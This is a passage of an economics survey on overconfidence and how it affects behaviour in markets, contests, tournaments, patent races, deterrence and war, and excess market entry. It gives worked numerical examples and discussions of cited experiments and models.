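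How clearly rivals see each other's preferences also matters, not just how often. In the theory of Dekel and colleagues, even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences clearly can destabilise behaviour that would be stable if nobody saw anything. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if what players see is almost uninformative, such behaviour remains stable however often they see it.

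Firms that meet repeatedly may not need to see each other's beliefs. If B sees A make 5.5 units and expects the same again, it cuts its own output to 3.25. A then makes about 5.9, B cuts back a little more, and their outputs approach 6 and 3 units. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players can reach the equilibrium this way without initially knowing each other's type. The objection is therefore strongest for one-off encounters and for markets where rivals can't tell which firm took which action.

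Dekel and colleagues prove that when players observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. The outcome in which two overconfident firms earn 11.52 each is far from efficient. The theory allows for any preferences, not just an inflated view of profits, so a new type of manager could copy the overconfident ones when he meets them but make only 3 units when he meets his own type. He would earn 11.52 against an overconfident manager and 18 against his own type, so his type would spread. Overconfidence is stable in the output example partly because the managers can differ in only one way.

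### Whether biased traders survive

Many economists have assumed that markets eliminate mistaken beliefs. Alchian and Friedman argued in the 1950s that profitable firms drive out firms that fail to maximise profits, even if nobody is deliberately maximising anything. *What to maximize if you must* cites a similar result for forecasts. Sandroni proved in 2000 that, in his model, traders who predict accurately drive out those who don't.

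Kyle and Wang accept that profits decide who survives, but show that a false belief can be more profitable than a true one. Benos reached a similar conclusion in 1998 about traders who overestimate the precision of their information, as Wang, Friedman and Bowen (2025) note in *Overconfidence and Market Performance*.

*On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market* (Hirshleifer and Luo, 2001) examines the question for a market with many competitors. Commitment is of little use there because no trader is large enough to make the others retreat. But overconfidence could still raise average profits by making traders take more risk. Suppose a share is underpriced by $1 on average, and a cautious trader who judges the risk correctly buys 100. An equally cautious trader who thinks the risk (measured by variance) is half as large buys 200 and makes $200 on average instead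 of $100. If the burden of risk grows with the square of the bet, as is usually assumed, the risk he takes fully offsets this profit, and he is no better off than if he hadn't traded. His approach could still spread if investors move their money to whoever earned most.

Some trading may depend on overconfidence. In *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018), the traders are large and trade only on private information. They trade with each other only if each believes his own signal is slightly more than twice as accurate as anyone else's. With less disagreement, each wants to hold back more than the others do, and trade stops. But everyone in the model is equally overconfident, so it doesn't show whether one who judged his signal correctly would earn more.

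### Overconfidence in a laboratory market

Wang, Friedman and Bowen built a small asset market to test whether overconfident people earn more. They recruited 112 people, mostly undergraduates, for 20 online sessions. In each session, eight of them traded an asset over 14 paid rounds of three minutes. At the end of each round, the asset paid 300 or 100 points with equal probability. Before trading, each person saw two balls drawn from a bag, and the colour of each ball was a clue to the payment. A weak clue was right 60% of the time and a strong one 80%.

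The researchers then asked people how much they thought the asset was worth and compared the answers with the values given by Bayes' rule. Two weak clues that both point to the high payment make it 69% likely, so the asset is worth about 238 points. Someone who says 258 is overconfident by 20 points.

In the first kind of market, every trader had weak clues, and in the second, every trader had strong ones. In the third, half had weak clues and half had strong ones, and everyone knew this. The fourth had the same mixture, but traders knew only that other people's clues might be better or worse than their own. Wang and colleagues consider the fourth kind the most realistic.

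Overconfidence clearly hurt experienced traders in the fourth market, where each point of overconfidence reduced profits by about 4.3 points. Someone overconfident by 20 points would therefore earn about 86 points less in a round than a trader with almost no bias, who made about 528. The researchers found no significant effect among inexperienced overconfident traders in any of the markets.

Wang and colleagues overstate their results in also reporting that overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits both when everyone had weak clues and when everyone knew about the mixture. The figures behind the claim measure how each market differed from the fourth one, where each point of overconfidence lowered profits by 4.3 points. Once that loss is included, each point of overconfidence raised profits by about 0.7 points in the known mixture and lowered them by about 1.4 when all clues were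 weak. The results for experienced traders also come from only six sessions, two of each type.

The experiment does not directly test Kyle and Wang's theory. Traders saw offers and prices but not each other's beliefs, so they had little reason to give way to someone overconfident. The researchers also did not find that overconfident people traded more, which the theory requires as its first step. The losses are consistent with the objection that overconfidence cannot work as a commitment when rivals can't see it.

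Trading didn't reduce people's overconfidence either. When Wang and colleagues asked traders how their profits would rank, the answers were about as overconfident after trading as before. But nobody had to leave the market for losing money, so the experiment shows more about whether traders learn than about whether markets remove those who don't.

Real investors may fail to learn from their results because they look at only some of them. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that people judge their skill by the gains and losses on shares they have sold, rather than by how their whole portfolio has done. Investors tend to sell shares that have gone up and keep those that have gone down (the disposition effect). Someone who owns five winners and five equally large losers, and sells only the winners, has made nothing overall but can look back on five successful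 sales. Investors can also remember their results as better than they were. The researchers found support for this in surveys and trading records of Dutch investors, and tested for cause and effect in an experiment. In their model, investors who learn this way become overconfident, trade more and earn less, and their overconfidence persists even though it has never been profitable.

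## Biased beliefs about ability in contests, tournaments and patent races

A manager who overestimates the profit on each unit produces more, and a rival with accurate beliefs responds by producing less. The effect of overconfidence is less predictable in contests, where a player who overestimates himself may work harder than his rival or ease off, depending on what he is wrong about.

### Two mistakes in the same contest

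Suppose two equally able players compete for a prize worth 1 in a Tullock contest. Player 1 spends x, player 2 spends y, and player 1 wins with probability x/(x + y). Each player keeps spending until one more unit of effort would add no more to his expected winnings than it costs. For player 1, that point comes when

y/(x + y)² = 1.

Player 2's condition is x/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions hold when each player spends 0.25. Each then wins half the time and earns 0.25 on average.

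Now suppose player 1 thinks his effort counts double, and player 2 knows this. Player 1 puts his own chance at 2x/(2x + y), so his condition becomes

2y/(2x + y)² = 1.

If both players still spent 0.25, the left-hand side would be only 0.89, and his last unit of effort would no longer seem worthwhile. Effort matters most when a contest is close, and he thinks he is comfortably ahead, so he cuts back to 0.228. He expects to win 65% of the time but wins 48%.

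If he instead judges the usefulness of effort correctly but thinks it costs half as much as it does, his condition is y/(x + y)² = 1/2. He raises his effort to 0.444, and player 2 reduces effort to 0.222.

| What player 1 believes | Player 1 spends | Player 2 spends | Player 1 wins | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| His effort counts double | 0.228 | 0.250 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.273 |
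| His effort counts tenfold | 0.129 | 0.230 | 36% | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Effort costs half as much | 0.444 | 0.222 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.111 |

The player who underestimates his costs wins two-thirds of the time and earns twice as much as his rival, but he would have earned more with accurate beliefs. No bias could raise his true earnings here. Player 2's condition implies that x = p², where p is player 1's true chance of winning. Player 1's true earnings are therefore p − p², which are highest when p is one-half, as it is with accurate beliefs.

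The result changes if player 1 really is stronger. Suppose effort costs player 2 twice as much as it costs player 1. With accurate beliefs, player 1 wins two-thirds of the time and earns 0.444. If he thinks effort costs him half as much as it does, he wins 80% of the time and earns 0.48, because his rival cuts her effort from 0.111 to 0.08. But if player 1 instead has double his rival's costs and thinks they are equal, his earnings fall from 0.111 to zero.

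When both players make the same mistake, the effect on their earnings depends on what they misjudge. If both think that effort costs half as much as it does, each spends 0.5 and earns nothing on average. If both think that their own effort counts double, each relaxes because he thinks he is ahead. Each then spends only 0.222 and earns 0.278 on average, which is more than each would earn if both were accurate.

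### Why the theorems disagree

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove for a wide range of contests that when two equally able players both overrate the effect of their effort, the more overconfident one works less and is more likely to lose. An increase in either player's bias lowers the effort of both. A large enough bias can make the more able player the likely loser.

Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that a moderately overconfident player can do better than an unbiased opponent, and can even gain in absolute terms. The overconfident player underestimates the cost of effort, so he works harder. His opponent works less, but total effort rises. Overestimating the prize has the same effect, because a player who thinks the prize is worth 2 and effort costs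 1 makes the same choice as one who thinks the prize is worth 1 and effort costs a half.

A player who thinks his effort counts double makes a very similar plan to one who thinks effort costs half as much as it does, because both believe they can get any given result for half its true cost. In the example, the first player spends 0.228 and expects 0.457 worth of effective effort, while the second plans 0.444 worth of effort for 0.222. The first stops when he has spent the money, so he delivers half of what he planned, while the second delivers everything he planned but pays double. A firm with a fixed budget is therefore more like the first player, and a firm that keeps spending until it has built what it planned is more like the second.

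It can also matter whether a player overrates himself or underrates his rival. The two are equivalent in the model of Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, because thinking your own effort counts double implies the same odds of winning as thinking your rival's counts half. But Ando (2004), in *Overconfidence in Economic Contests*, finds that players who overestimate their own ability always become more aggressive, while those who underestimate their rival's may not. In Ando's model, ability is how much a player stands to gain by winning. A player who thinks his rival has little to gain expects little effort from her, and may decide he needs little himself.

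Bansah, Neilson and Lee (2024), in *Overconfidence, underconfidence, and entry in contests*, find a similar split when players misjudge the probability of winning directly. A player who overestimates his own probability works harder and earns more than his accurate rival. If he underestimates his rival's probability, both players work less and he earns less than she does. This is probably because a player who overestimates his own probability also overestimates how much each unit of effort adds to it, whereas a player who underestimates his rival's probability thinks there is less of it for him to win from her.

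Santos-Pinto and Sekeris object that inflated probabilities can exceed 100%. If player 1 in the example believed his chance of winning was double the true figure, he would win two-thirds of the time and believe that his chance was 133%. They also argue that leaders, entrepreneurs and managers usually know what the prize is worth and what effort costs, but misjudge their prospects. This describes a lawsuit with agreed fees reasonably well, but it fits a long research project less well because nobody knows at the start how much work the project will take.

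### Underdogs and crowded contests

A player who overrates his effort relaxes only if he already thinks he is likely to win. If he thinks he is behind, he tries harder, because the prize now seems within reach.

Suppose player 1's effort counts a quarter as much as his rival's, but he thinks it counts half as much. He raises his spending from 0.16 to 0.24, and his rival raises hers from 0.16 to 0.18 to protect her lead. He now wins 24% of the time instead of 20%, but his average earnings fall from 0.04 to less than 0.01.

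In a crowded contest, everyone is an underdog. If n equally able players all think that their own effort counts λ times as much as it does, each spends

λ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)².

Suppose each of n players thinks his effort counts λ times as much as it does. Spending rises with λ until λ reaches n − 1, and then falls. Any overconfidence therefore reduces spending when there are two players, but with five players spending rises until λ reaches four.

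Together, overconfident players can spend more than the prize is worth, which accurate players in these contests never do. If the prize is worth 1, five accurate players spend 0.16 each, or 0.8 in total. If all five think that their own effort counts double, they spend 0.222 each, or 1.11 in total. Each thinks he has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects to make a profit, but loses 0.022 on average. A sixth player with accurate beliefs would stay out, because even the first small amount he spent would add only 0.9 times that amount to his expected winnings. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris calculate that five players together spend more than the prize if they overrate their effort by a factor of more than about 1.5. At that level, a player with a 20% chance of winning thinks it is about 28%, which is not an extreme bias.

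If only some of the players are overconfident, they work harder than the accurate ones as long as λ is below (n − 1)². With five players, the overconfident ones work harder and win more often unless they overrate their effort by a factor of 16 or more. This result assumes everyone is equally able. In another version, some players have low ability and wrongly think they are as good as the rest. If there are at least two high-ability players, the low-ability players always work less and win less often than the high-ability ones, although they work harder than they would if they knew their true ability.

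People spend more than the equilibrium level in laboratory contests. Lien, Zhao and Zheng, in *Perception Bias in Tullock Contests*, cite a review that puts the rate of this overbidding at 72%. Overconfidence is one possible explanation, but players may also have unusual attitudes to risk or give too much weight to small chances of winning. Players who overrate the effect of their effort should spend too little in two-player contests, so this bias cannot explain overspending there. Underestimating the cost of effort could explain it, but experimenters usually tell people exactly what each unit costs. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris suggest an experiment that varies both people's confidence and the number of players, which would test their theory more directly.

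### Tournaments

In the tournament model that Lazear and Rosen introduced in 1981, each player's output is the sum of his effort and luck, and the player with the highest output wins. The standard example is two employees competing for a promotion.

In a tournament, a slightly overconfident player works harder than an equally able rival who judges his own ability accurately. He thinks each additional hour of work produces more, which encourages him to work harder, but he also feels further ahead, which encourages him to work less. The first effect is stronger when the bias is small, and the second when it is large. In a Tullock contest, overconfidence only makes a player feel further ahead, because 10% more effort improves his odds by about 10% however highly he rates himself.

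Suppose two players compete for a prize, and the cost of effort is half its square. The difference in their luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the prize is just large enough that two accurate players would each choose an effort of 1. If player 1 thinks his effort is 20% more productive than it is, he chooses 1.13, his rival chooses 0.99, and he wins 55% of the time. If he thinks his effort is three times as productive as it is, he chooses only 0.86 and wins 45% of the time, though he believes his chance is 94%.

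Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Are Overconfident Players More Likely to Win Tournaments and Contests?*, proves this pattern. As in the earlier output example, the overconfident player can gain only if his rival reduces her effort, which she does when he is slightly overconfident. In one example, a player who overrates his productivity by 20% wins noticeably more often but earns only about 0.1% more.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, extend the result to two players who may both be biased. In both tournaments and Tullock contests, for any given level of the rival's confidence, a player works harder than the rival and is more likely to win if his own confidence lies between two thresholds. This range can include accurate and even underconfident players. In the simple Tullock contest, if the rival thinks her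 effort counts twice as much as it does, the player has the better chance when he thinks his own counts between half and twice as much as it does. If the rival is accurate, the two thresholds meet in this contest, and any bias makes the player less likely to win than the rival.

A tournament can select people for their confidence as well as their ability. *Overconfidence and Gender Equality in the Labor Market* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2023) presents a promotion model in which overconfident workers exert more effort, win promotion more often and have faster wage growth. Among promoted workers, however, those who are not overconfident have higher ability on average.

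Players can also choose how much risk to take. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, find that overconfident players may choose safer strategies than players who judge their ability accurately, and may then work harder. A player who thinks he is better than his rival has a reason to limit the role of luck, because bad luck could deprive him of a prize he expects to win. Overprecision can instead lead players to take more risk. Santos-Pinto describes a model by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers underestimate the risk of their projects and are more likely to become chief executive.

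### When an early win feeds overconfidence

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, let a player's bias change as a contest goes on, whereas the models so far have kept it fixed. Four players meet in two semi-finals, and the winners meet in a final. Three are incumbents whose ability everyone knows. The fourth is a newcomer, who may be better or worse than they are and doesn't know which. An overconfident newcomer initially overestimates the chance that he is better. If he wins his semi-final, he updates his estimate by Bayes' rule, and so does his opponent in the final.

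Suppose a good newcomer is twice as able as the incumbents and a bad one is half as able. With equal effort, a good newcomer wins his semi-final two-thirds of the time and a bad one wins one-third of the time. The table shows how a win changes the newcomer's belief about his ability.

| | True chance that he is good | His own estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prospect, before | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
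| Weak prospect, after a win | 18% | 46% | 28 points |
| Strong prospect, before | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Strong prospect, after a win | 75% | 89% | 14 points |

Winning makes the weak prospect more overconfident, even though he has reasoned correctly from his starting point. The strong prospect becomes less overconfident, because his estimate was already high and has little room to rise.

Overconfidence can help a newcomer win the whole contest. Suppose the true chance that he is good is 25%. If he knows this, he works less hard in the semi-final than his opponent and wins the contest 17.5% of the time. If he thinks the chance is 75%, he works harder than his opponent and wins it 21.8% of the time. But the extra effort costs more than the extra wins are worth. When the prize is worth 10 and a unit of effort costs 1, his average earnings fall from about 0.50 to 0.39.

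Working harder in the semi-final also makes a win weaker evidence of ability, since a strong player would not have needed to try so hard. If the newcomer reaches the final, he is therefore slightly less likely to be good, and his chance of winning it falls from 47% to 46%. His better chance of winning the semi-final more than makes up for this.

Uncertainty about ability can also reverse the two-player theorem. Suppose a bad newcomer would be half as able as his opponent in the final, and a good newcomer would be one and a half times as able. The final is then closer if the newcomer is good. An overconfident newcomer thinks this closer contest is more likely than it is, so he works harder than his opponent and wins more often than he would with a smaller bias.

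Confidence and success can also reinforce each other. Santos-Pinto describes a 2007 model by Krähmer in which players learn about their relative ability from repeated contests. A player who overestimates himself tends to work hard, win more and become more confident, while one who underestimates himself gets discouraged and stops learning how good he is.

### Racing for a discovery

In a patent race, more spending brings a discovery sooner on average, but nobody knows when it will come. Economists describe a firm's progress by its discovery rate. A firm with a rate of 10% a year has about a 10% chance of making the discovery in the next year if nobody has made it yet. If two firms have constant rates, each firm's probability of winning equals its share of their combined rate.

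This is the same formula as in a Tullock contest. So if two equally able firms pay all their costs at the start and don't mind waiting for the prize, a firm that overrates its discovery rate spends less than a rival that judges its own rate accurately, and usually loses.

The result changes if the firms pay as they go. Suppose the prize is worth $30 million, and a firm that spends $1 million a year has a discovery rate of 10% a year. To double its rate, it has to spend four times as much. Two firms with accurate beliefs each spend $1 million a year and each expect to earn $10 million. If firm A thinks its rate is twice what it really is, it spends $1.78 million a year, and firm B responds by spending $1.15 million.

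Firm A spends more because it expects the race to end soon, so a high annual cost seems less important. It wins 55% of the time, but its expected earnings fall to $9.2 million, and B's fall to $8.6 million. The race lasts 4.2 years on average instead of five. A's overconfidence doesn't work as a commitment here because B spends more instead of cutting back.

Overconfidence can also lead a firm to enter a race it should stay out of. Suppose a research programme costs $5 million a year, the prize is worth $100 million, and the firm's true discovery rate is 4% a year. Each year of research is worth $4 million on average, so the firm should stay out. If it thinks the rate is 8%, it enters and loses an average of $1 million for every year the race lasts. With a constant rate, even ten years of failure don't change the calculation, so the firm never quits unless it learns something about the rate.

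Real firms often don't know whether their method works. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models a race in which two firms choose between a traditional method and an innovative one, and share a belief about how likely the innovative one is to be good. To see how overconfidence affects when a firm quits, suppose its method either gives it a discovery rate of 20% or doesn't work at all. Each year without a discovery makes success look less likely. With the same costs and prize as before, the firm should quit once it thinks the method has less than a one-in-four chance of working.

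If the firm correctly believes its method has an even chance of working, it gives up after about five and a half years without a discovery. If it starts out 80% sure, it carries on for more than twelve. But if it correctly judges the chance to be even and overestimates only the rate of discovery with a working method, at 40% a year instead of 20%, it gives up after less than five years, because it takes each year of failure as stronger evidence against the method. A firm that quits may also start again. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, find that when results take time to arrive, investors alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks.

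A firm that has fallen behind may have to decide whether to quit before it learns anything about its method. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's discovery rate depends on how long it has been doing research. If both firms would lose money by racing until one of them made the discovery, even a tiny head start keeps the other firm out. A follower that overrates its discovery rate might expect to profit from the full race and refuse to leave. If the leader knows this, it can no longer expect to have the race to itself and may quit instead. If it doesn't know, both stay in and lose money.

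## When displayed confidence deters rivals

A manager's overconfidence makes rivals retreat only if they can tell that he is overconfident. A display of confidence seems to avoid this problem, because the player makes sure that rivals see it. The argument that displays deter has four premises: the rival sees the display, she takes it as evidence that the player is strong or determined to fight, she would rather yield to a strong opponent than compete with one, and she cannot easily check the claim.

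The last premise often fails. As Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2018) note in *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, a red deer stag that challenges the holder of a harem first roars at him, and the two assess each other before deciding whether to fight. Two companies with products on sale can buy and test each other's products. A research programme that has produced nothing yet is much harder to check, so displaying confidence about it is more likely to deter rivals.

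### What makes a display believable

Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why a rival should ignore a boast that takes no effort or risk to make. Suppose a state would demand less territory from an opponent that announced it was ready to fight. Every opponent would then make that announcement, whether or not it was ready. The announcement would therefore carry no information, and the state would make the same demand with or without it.

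Announcements can carry information if making them involves a loss or the risk of one. Fearon lists five common ways for a state to take on such a loss or risk: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making promises at home that a leader would suffer for breaking.

The last of these works through the risk of being caught. Suppose a display of confidence makes the rival yield, which is worth 6 to the player, but the player loses 10 if his claim is found to be false. A weak player with a 70% chance of being found out would lose 1 on average by bluffing. He therefore doesn't bluff, so rivals can believe the players who do display confidence.

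A weak player who sincerely thinks he is strong will make the display anyway. His rival yields, but he is as likely to be found out as the bluffer, so he also loses 1 on average. He wins more often than a weak player who knows he is weak, but ends up worse off. Any penalty heavy enough to deter deliberate bluffers will also leave overconfident players worse off, unless believing the claim makes it harder to see through. If sincerity cut the chance of being found out to 50%, the overconfident player would gain 1 on average.

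In 2006, President George W. Bush said of his own confidence, "You can't fake it. You have to believe it" (quoted in Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012). Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) provide some experimental support for this, finding that people whose confidence had risen through motivated reasoning were more persuasive.

But sincerely mistaken players also make the display less informative. Suppose a rival earns 10 if she competes and wins, nothing if she competes and loses, and 5.5 if she yields. She beats weak players 80% of the time and strong ones 30% of the time. She should yield only if more than half of the players who make the display are strong. If too many of them are overconfident, she should compete with everyone, and the display no longer deters her from competing even with strong players.

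### An experiment on scaring off competitors

Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, tested whether people inflate their confidence to scare off competitors, and whether it works. Their 464 subjects, nearly all students in Amsterdam, had eight minutes to answer 15 questions from an IQ test. Each person then stated, as a percentage, the chance that they had scored in the top two of their group of four. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates.

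In the deterrence sessions, half the subjects (the senders) knew that a paired receiver would see their number. The receiver then chose whether to compete with the sender on their test scores. The winner got €10 and the loser nothing. In most of these sessions, a receiver who stayed out got €5.50 and the sender got €10.

Exaggerating was cheap under the payment rule. A sender who thought his chance was 60% and said 80% gave up only €0.40 on average, while one who thought it was 30% and said 80% gave up €2.50. Stating a high number therefore cost less for senders who believed it, so the number was some evidence of their actual confidence.

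Men stated an average confidence of 65% when nobody else would see the number, and male senders stated 73% when it might deter a receiver from competing. Women's statements did not rise significantly. Being seen had little effect by itself. When receivers saw the number but had to compete anyway, male senders stated only 3 points more than men did in private, a difference that could easily be chance. The published version, *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018), also reports that men exaggerated in this way.

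Confident senders deterred receivers. When staying out paid €5.50, 23 of the 25 receivers whose stated confidence was at least as high as the sender's chose to compete. Only 4 of the 23 who were less confident than the sender did so. This comparison overstates the display's effect, because people with little confidence in themselves are more likely to stay out whatever they see. But the sender's stated confidence still affected receivers' choices when the researchers separated the two influences statistically.

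Receivers seemed to take the numbers at face value, so senders could have gained by exaggerating more. Charness and colleagues calculate that senders should have exaggerated by about 20 points on average, roughly twice as much as the men did.

Displaying confidence did little to deter rivals when staying out paid poorly. A receiver who gets €5.50 for staying out should compete only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 55%. In the first few deterrence sessions, staying out paid only €3.50, which lowered the threshold to 35%, and 28 of 30 receivers competed.

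People also hid their confidence when it suited them. In another set of sessions, where senders earned more if the receiver competed, male senders stated 53% confidence and female senders 51%.

Calculation doesn't fully explain men's stated confidence, though. Male receivers in the deterrence sessions stated 76% confidence, although nobody would see their answers. Charness and colleagues suggest that men exaggerate automatically in situations that resemble ones where exaggerating helps. These men may also have believed what they said. If they had only been pretending, they should have competed less often than women who stated the same confidence, but the researchers found no significant difference. With only 48 receivers, they could easily have missed one.

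### Who should show strength and who should hide it

In the experiment, a deterred receiver left and the sender took the prize. Often a rival can't or won't leave, and a display can at most make her try less hard. Denter and colleagues study a newcomer of unknown talent who faces an incumbent whose talent everyone knows. Before they compete in a Tullock contest, the newcomer can spend resources on a display that reveals his talent.

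Whether a contestant should reveal who he is depends on how his rivals would respond. One example is a mystery swimmer who is due to race the best high-school swimmers. If he is Michael Phelps, he should leak his name, because the others will see that they have little chance and stop trying. If he is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion well past his prime, he should keep his name secret, because the others would train harder for a race they might win.

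Suppose the prize is worth 1, and a newcomer who is twice as able as the incumbent pays half as much for the same effort. The newcomer is equally likely to be a quarter as able as the incumbent, just as able, twice as able or ten times as able. If only the most able type shows off, the incumbent spends 0.19 against a newcomer who doesn't.

| Newcomer's ability relative to the incumbent's | She spends, if she knows it | He wins, if she knows it | He wins, if he stays silent |
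|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.16 | 20% | 13% |
| Equal | 0.25 | 50% | 56% |
| Double | 0.22 | 67% | 69% |
| Ten times | 0.08 | 91% | 86% |

Even a newcomer who is twice as able as the incumbent does better by not displaying confidence. Only the exceptional newcomer gains from a display. The display itself takes 0.04 off his payoff, but it would take 0.20 off the payoff of the newcomer with double ability, who would gain only 0.16 by passing for exceptional. The incumbent benefits too, because she no longer wastes effort on a contest she will almost certainly lose. The weakest newcomer would like her to know how weak he is, but he can't credibly tell her.

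If an overconfident newcomer is twice as able as the incumbent but thinks he is ten times as able, he may mistakenly spend resources on a display that reveals his real talent and makes her work harder.

Rivals may also read a display of confidence as a sign that a player is good but not among the best. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) show that when observers have some other information about ability, those in the middle may signal to distinguish themselves from the weak, while the best don't bother.

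### When both sides are confident

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In an example from Fearon, two states can divide $100 or fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from war, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no division can satisfy both. With these costs, bargaining fails once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%.

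Fearon considers this explanation, known as mutual optimism, incomplete. Fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only because each knows something the other doesn't. Both would gain by sharing what they know and avoiding the war. But each also has a reason to exaggerate their side's strength to win concessions, or to conceal it to protect a surprise attack. A leader whose side really is strong may therefore be unable to convince the other by talking.

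Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational leaders should lose their optimism when they see that the other side is willing to fight. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might want to play with a 4, since it would beat a random roll more often than it would lose. But Bob will also refuse to play with a low number, so if he agrees, he must have at least a 4, and Alice can't win with hers. Both therefore refuse to play with a 4 and, by the same reasoning, with a 5. A player with a 6 could then only tie, which isn't worth the fee, so they never play.

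Fey and Ramsay prove that the same holds for war if either side can insist on a settlement, fighting costs more than settling, and both sides know when war is about to start. The result still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as ignoring bad news. It can fail if leaders start out with beliefs that differ for reasons other than information, and overconfidence can be such a belief. A general convinced that his troops are the bravest may expect to beat even an enemy who has rolled a 6.

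Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the proof assumes that one side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In the standard model of crisis bargaining, one state makes an offer, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose they are dividing $100, war costs each of them $10, and the state that receives the offer has either a 75% or a 25% chance of winning. It will accept $65 if it is strong and $15 if it is weak. Offering $65 guarantees peace, but offering $15 is more profitable on average if the chance that the opponent is strong is below about 71%. If the first state offers $15 and the opponent is strong, they go to war.

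Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism, but neither state has to be overconfident. The strong state is right about its strength, and the other has taken a sensible risk.

Once the strong state rejects the $15, the other state would like to make a better offer. Fey and Ramsay object that war happens only because the model rules this out. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if a state could always prevent war by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything. In their model with three levels of strength, the state making the offer may also stay too optimistic after a rejection to make an offer that guarantees peace. Fey and Ramsay argue in a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), that when either side can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism need not lead to war.

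The assumption that one side can start a fight alone seems to fit most real competition better, since nobody needs a rival's consent to invade a country or enter a market. But the dice example still suggests that a rival who sees a display of confidence and competes anyway is probably stronger than she seemed.

People do not always reason this way. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues had people play the leaders of countries in conflict. Players were overconfident on average about how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so something else, such as a taste for competition, may have caused both the confidence and the attacks. The study also doesn't show how opponents react to a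 confident display, because it links players' expectations to their own aggression.

### When a display provokes

A display provokes a rival when it makes the contest look closer than the rival had thought. Suppose a newcomer is a quarter as able as the incumbent, and the incumbent knows it. The incumbent spends 0.16, and the newcomer wins 20% of the time. If he convinces her that he is her equal, she raises her spending to 0.25, and he would then do best to give up. If he could convince her that he was ten times as able as her, she would spend only 0.08, and he would win about 43% of the time. A modest exaggeration therefore leaves him worse off than none, and the larger one that would help him is much harder to believe.

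The rival's opinion of herself also matters. An accurate incumbent who learns that the newcomer is ten times as able spends 0.08. An incumbent who overestimates the effect of her own effort fivefold thinks she might win, and spends about 0.25 if the newcomer knows about her bias. She loses money, but the newcomer also earns less than he would against an accurate rival.

A show of strength is more likely to provoke a strong rival than a weak one. *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals* (Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus, 2025) studies contests in which whoever makes the most effort always wins. A strong challenger gains by looking weak to a strong rival, who then relaxes. A weak challenger gains by looking strong to a weak rival, who becomes discouraged.

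Building a reputation for strength can also provoke rivals before it deters any. Suppose a challenger faces a strong rival first and a weak one afterwards. A weak challenger has a reason to fight unusually hard for the first win, because it would discourage the second rival. The first rival expects this and fights harder too. Catepillán and colleagues find that when the two rivals differ in strength, the challenger loses more in the first contest than he gains in the second. He would do better to face both at once, before either can learn from the other's result.

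## Why too many competitors enter a market

New businesses often fail within a few years, which suggests that rivals' confidence doesn't deter enough people from entering a market. These failures aren't necessarily mistakes, because some owners plan to make a quick profit and leave, and others knowingly accept a likely loss for a small chance of a fortune. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) used a laboratory market to test whether overconfidence also leads people to enter.

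### The entry experiment

Groups of 12 to 16 people played 24 rounds. In each round, everyone had $10, learned the market's capacity, which was two, four, six or eight, and then chose at the same time whether to enter. Those who stayed out kept their $10. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared a gain of $50, and the other entrants lost their $10. With a capacity of two, the top entrant gained $33 and the second $17, according to *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019), a later attempt to repeat the experiment.

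Together, the entrants therefore earned $50 minus $10 for each entrant beyond capacity. If the capacity was two, seven entrants broke even as a group, and eight lost a total of $10.

Chance decided the entrants' ranks in 12 of the rounds, and their skill at puzzles or at a quiz on sport and current events decided them in the other 12. Nobody learned their rank until the end. The same people played both kinds of round, so a general taste for gambling could not explain any extra entry when skill counted.

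For half the sessions, the invitation said earnings would depend on skill, so people who thought they were good at trivia could volunteer. The table shows the entrants' average total profit per round.

| | Chance sets the ranks | Skill sets the ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Invitation that mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |

Among people recruited with an ordinary invitation, about one more entered a skill round than a chance round. Among people who had volunteered for a test of skill, the difference was nearly three, and the entrants lost money as a group.

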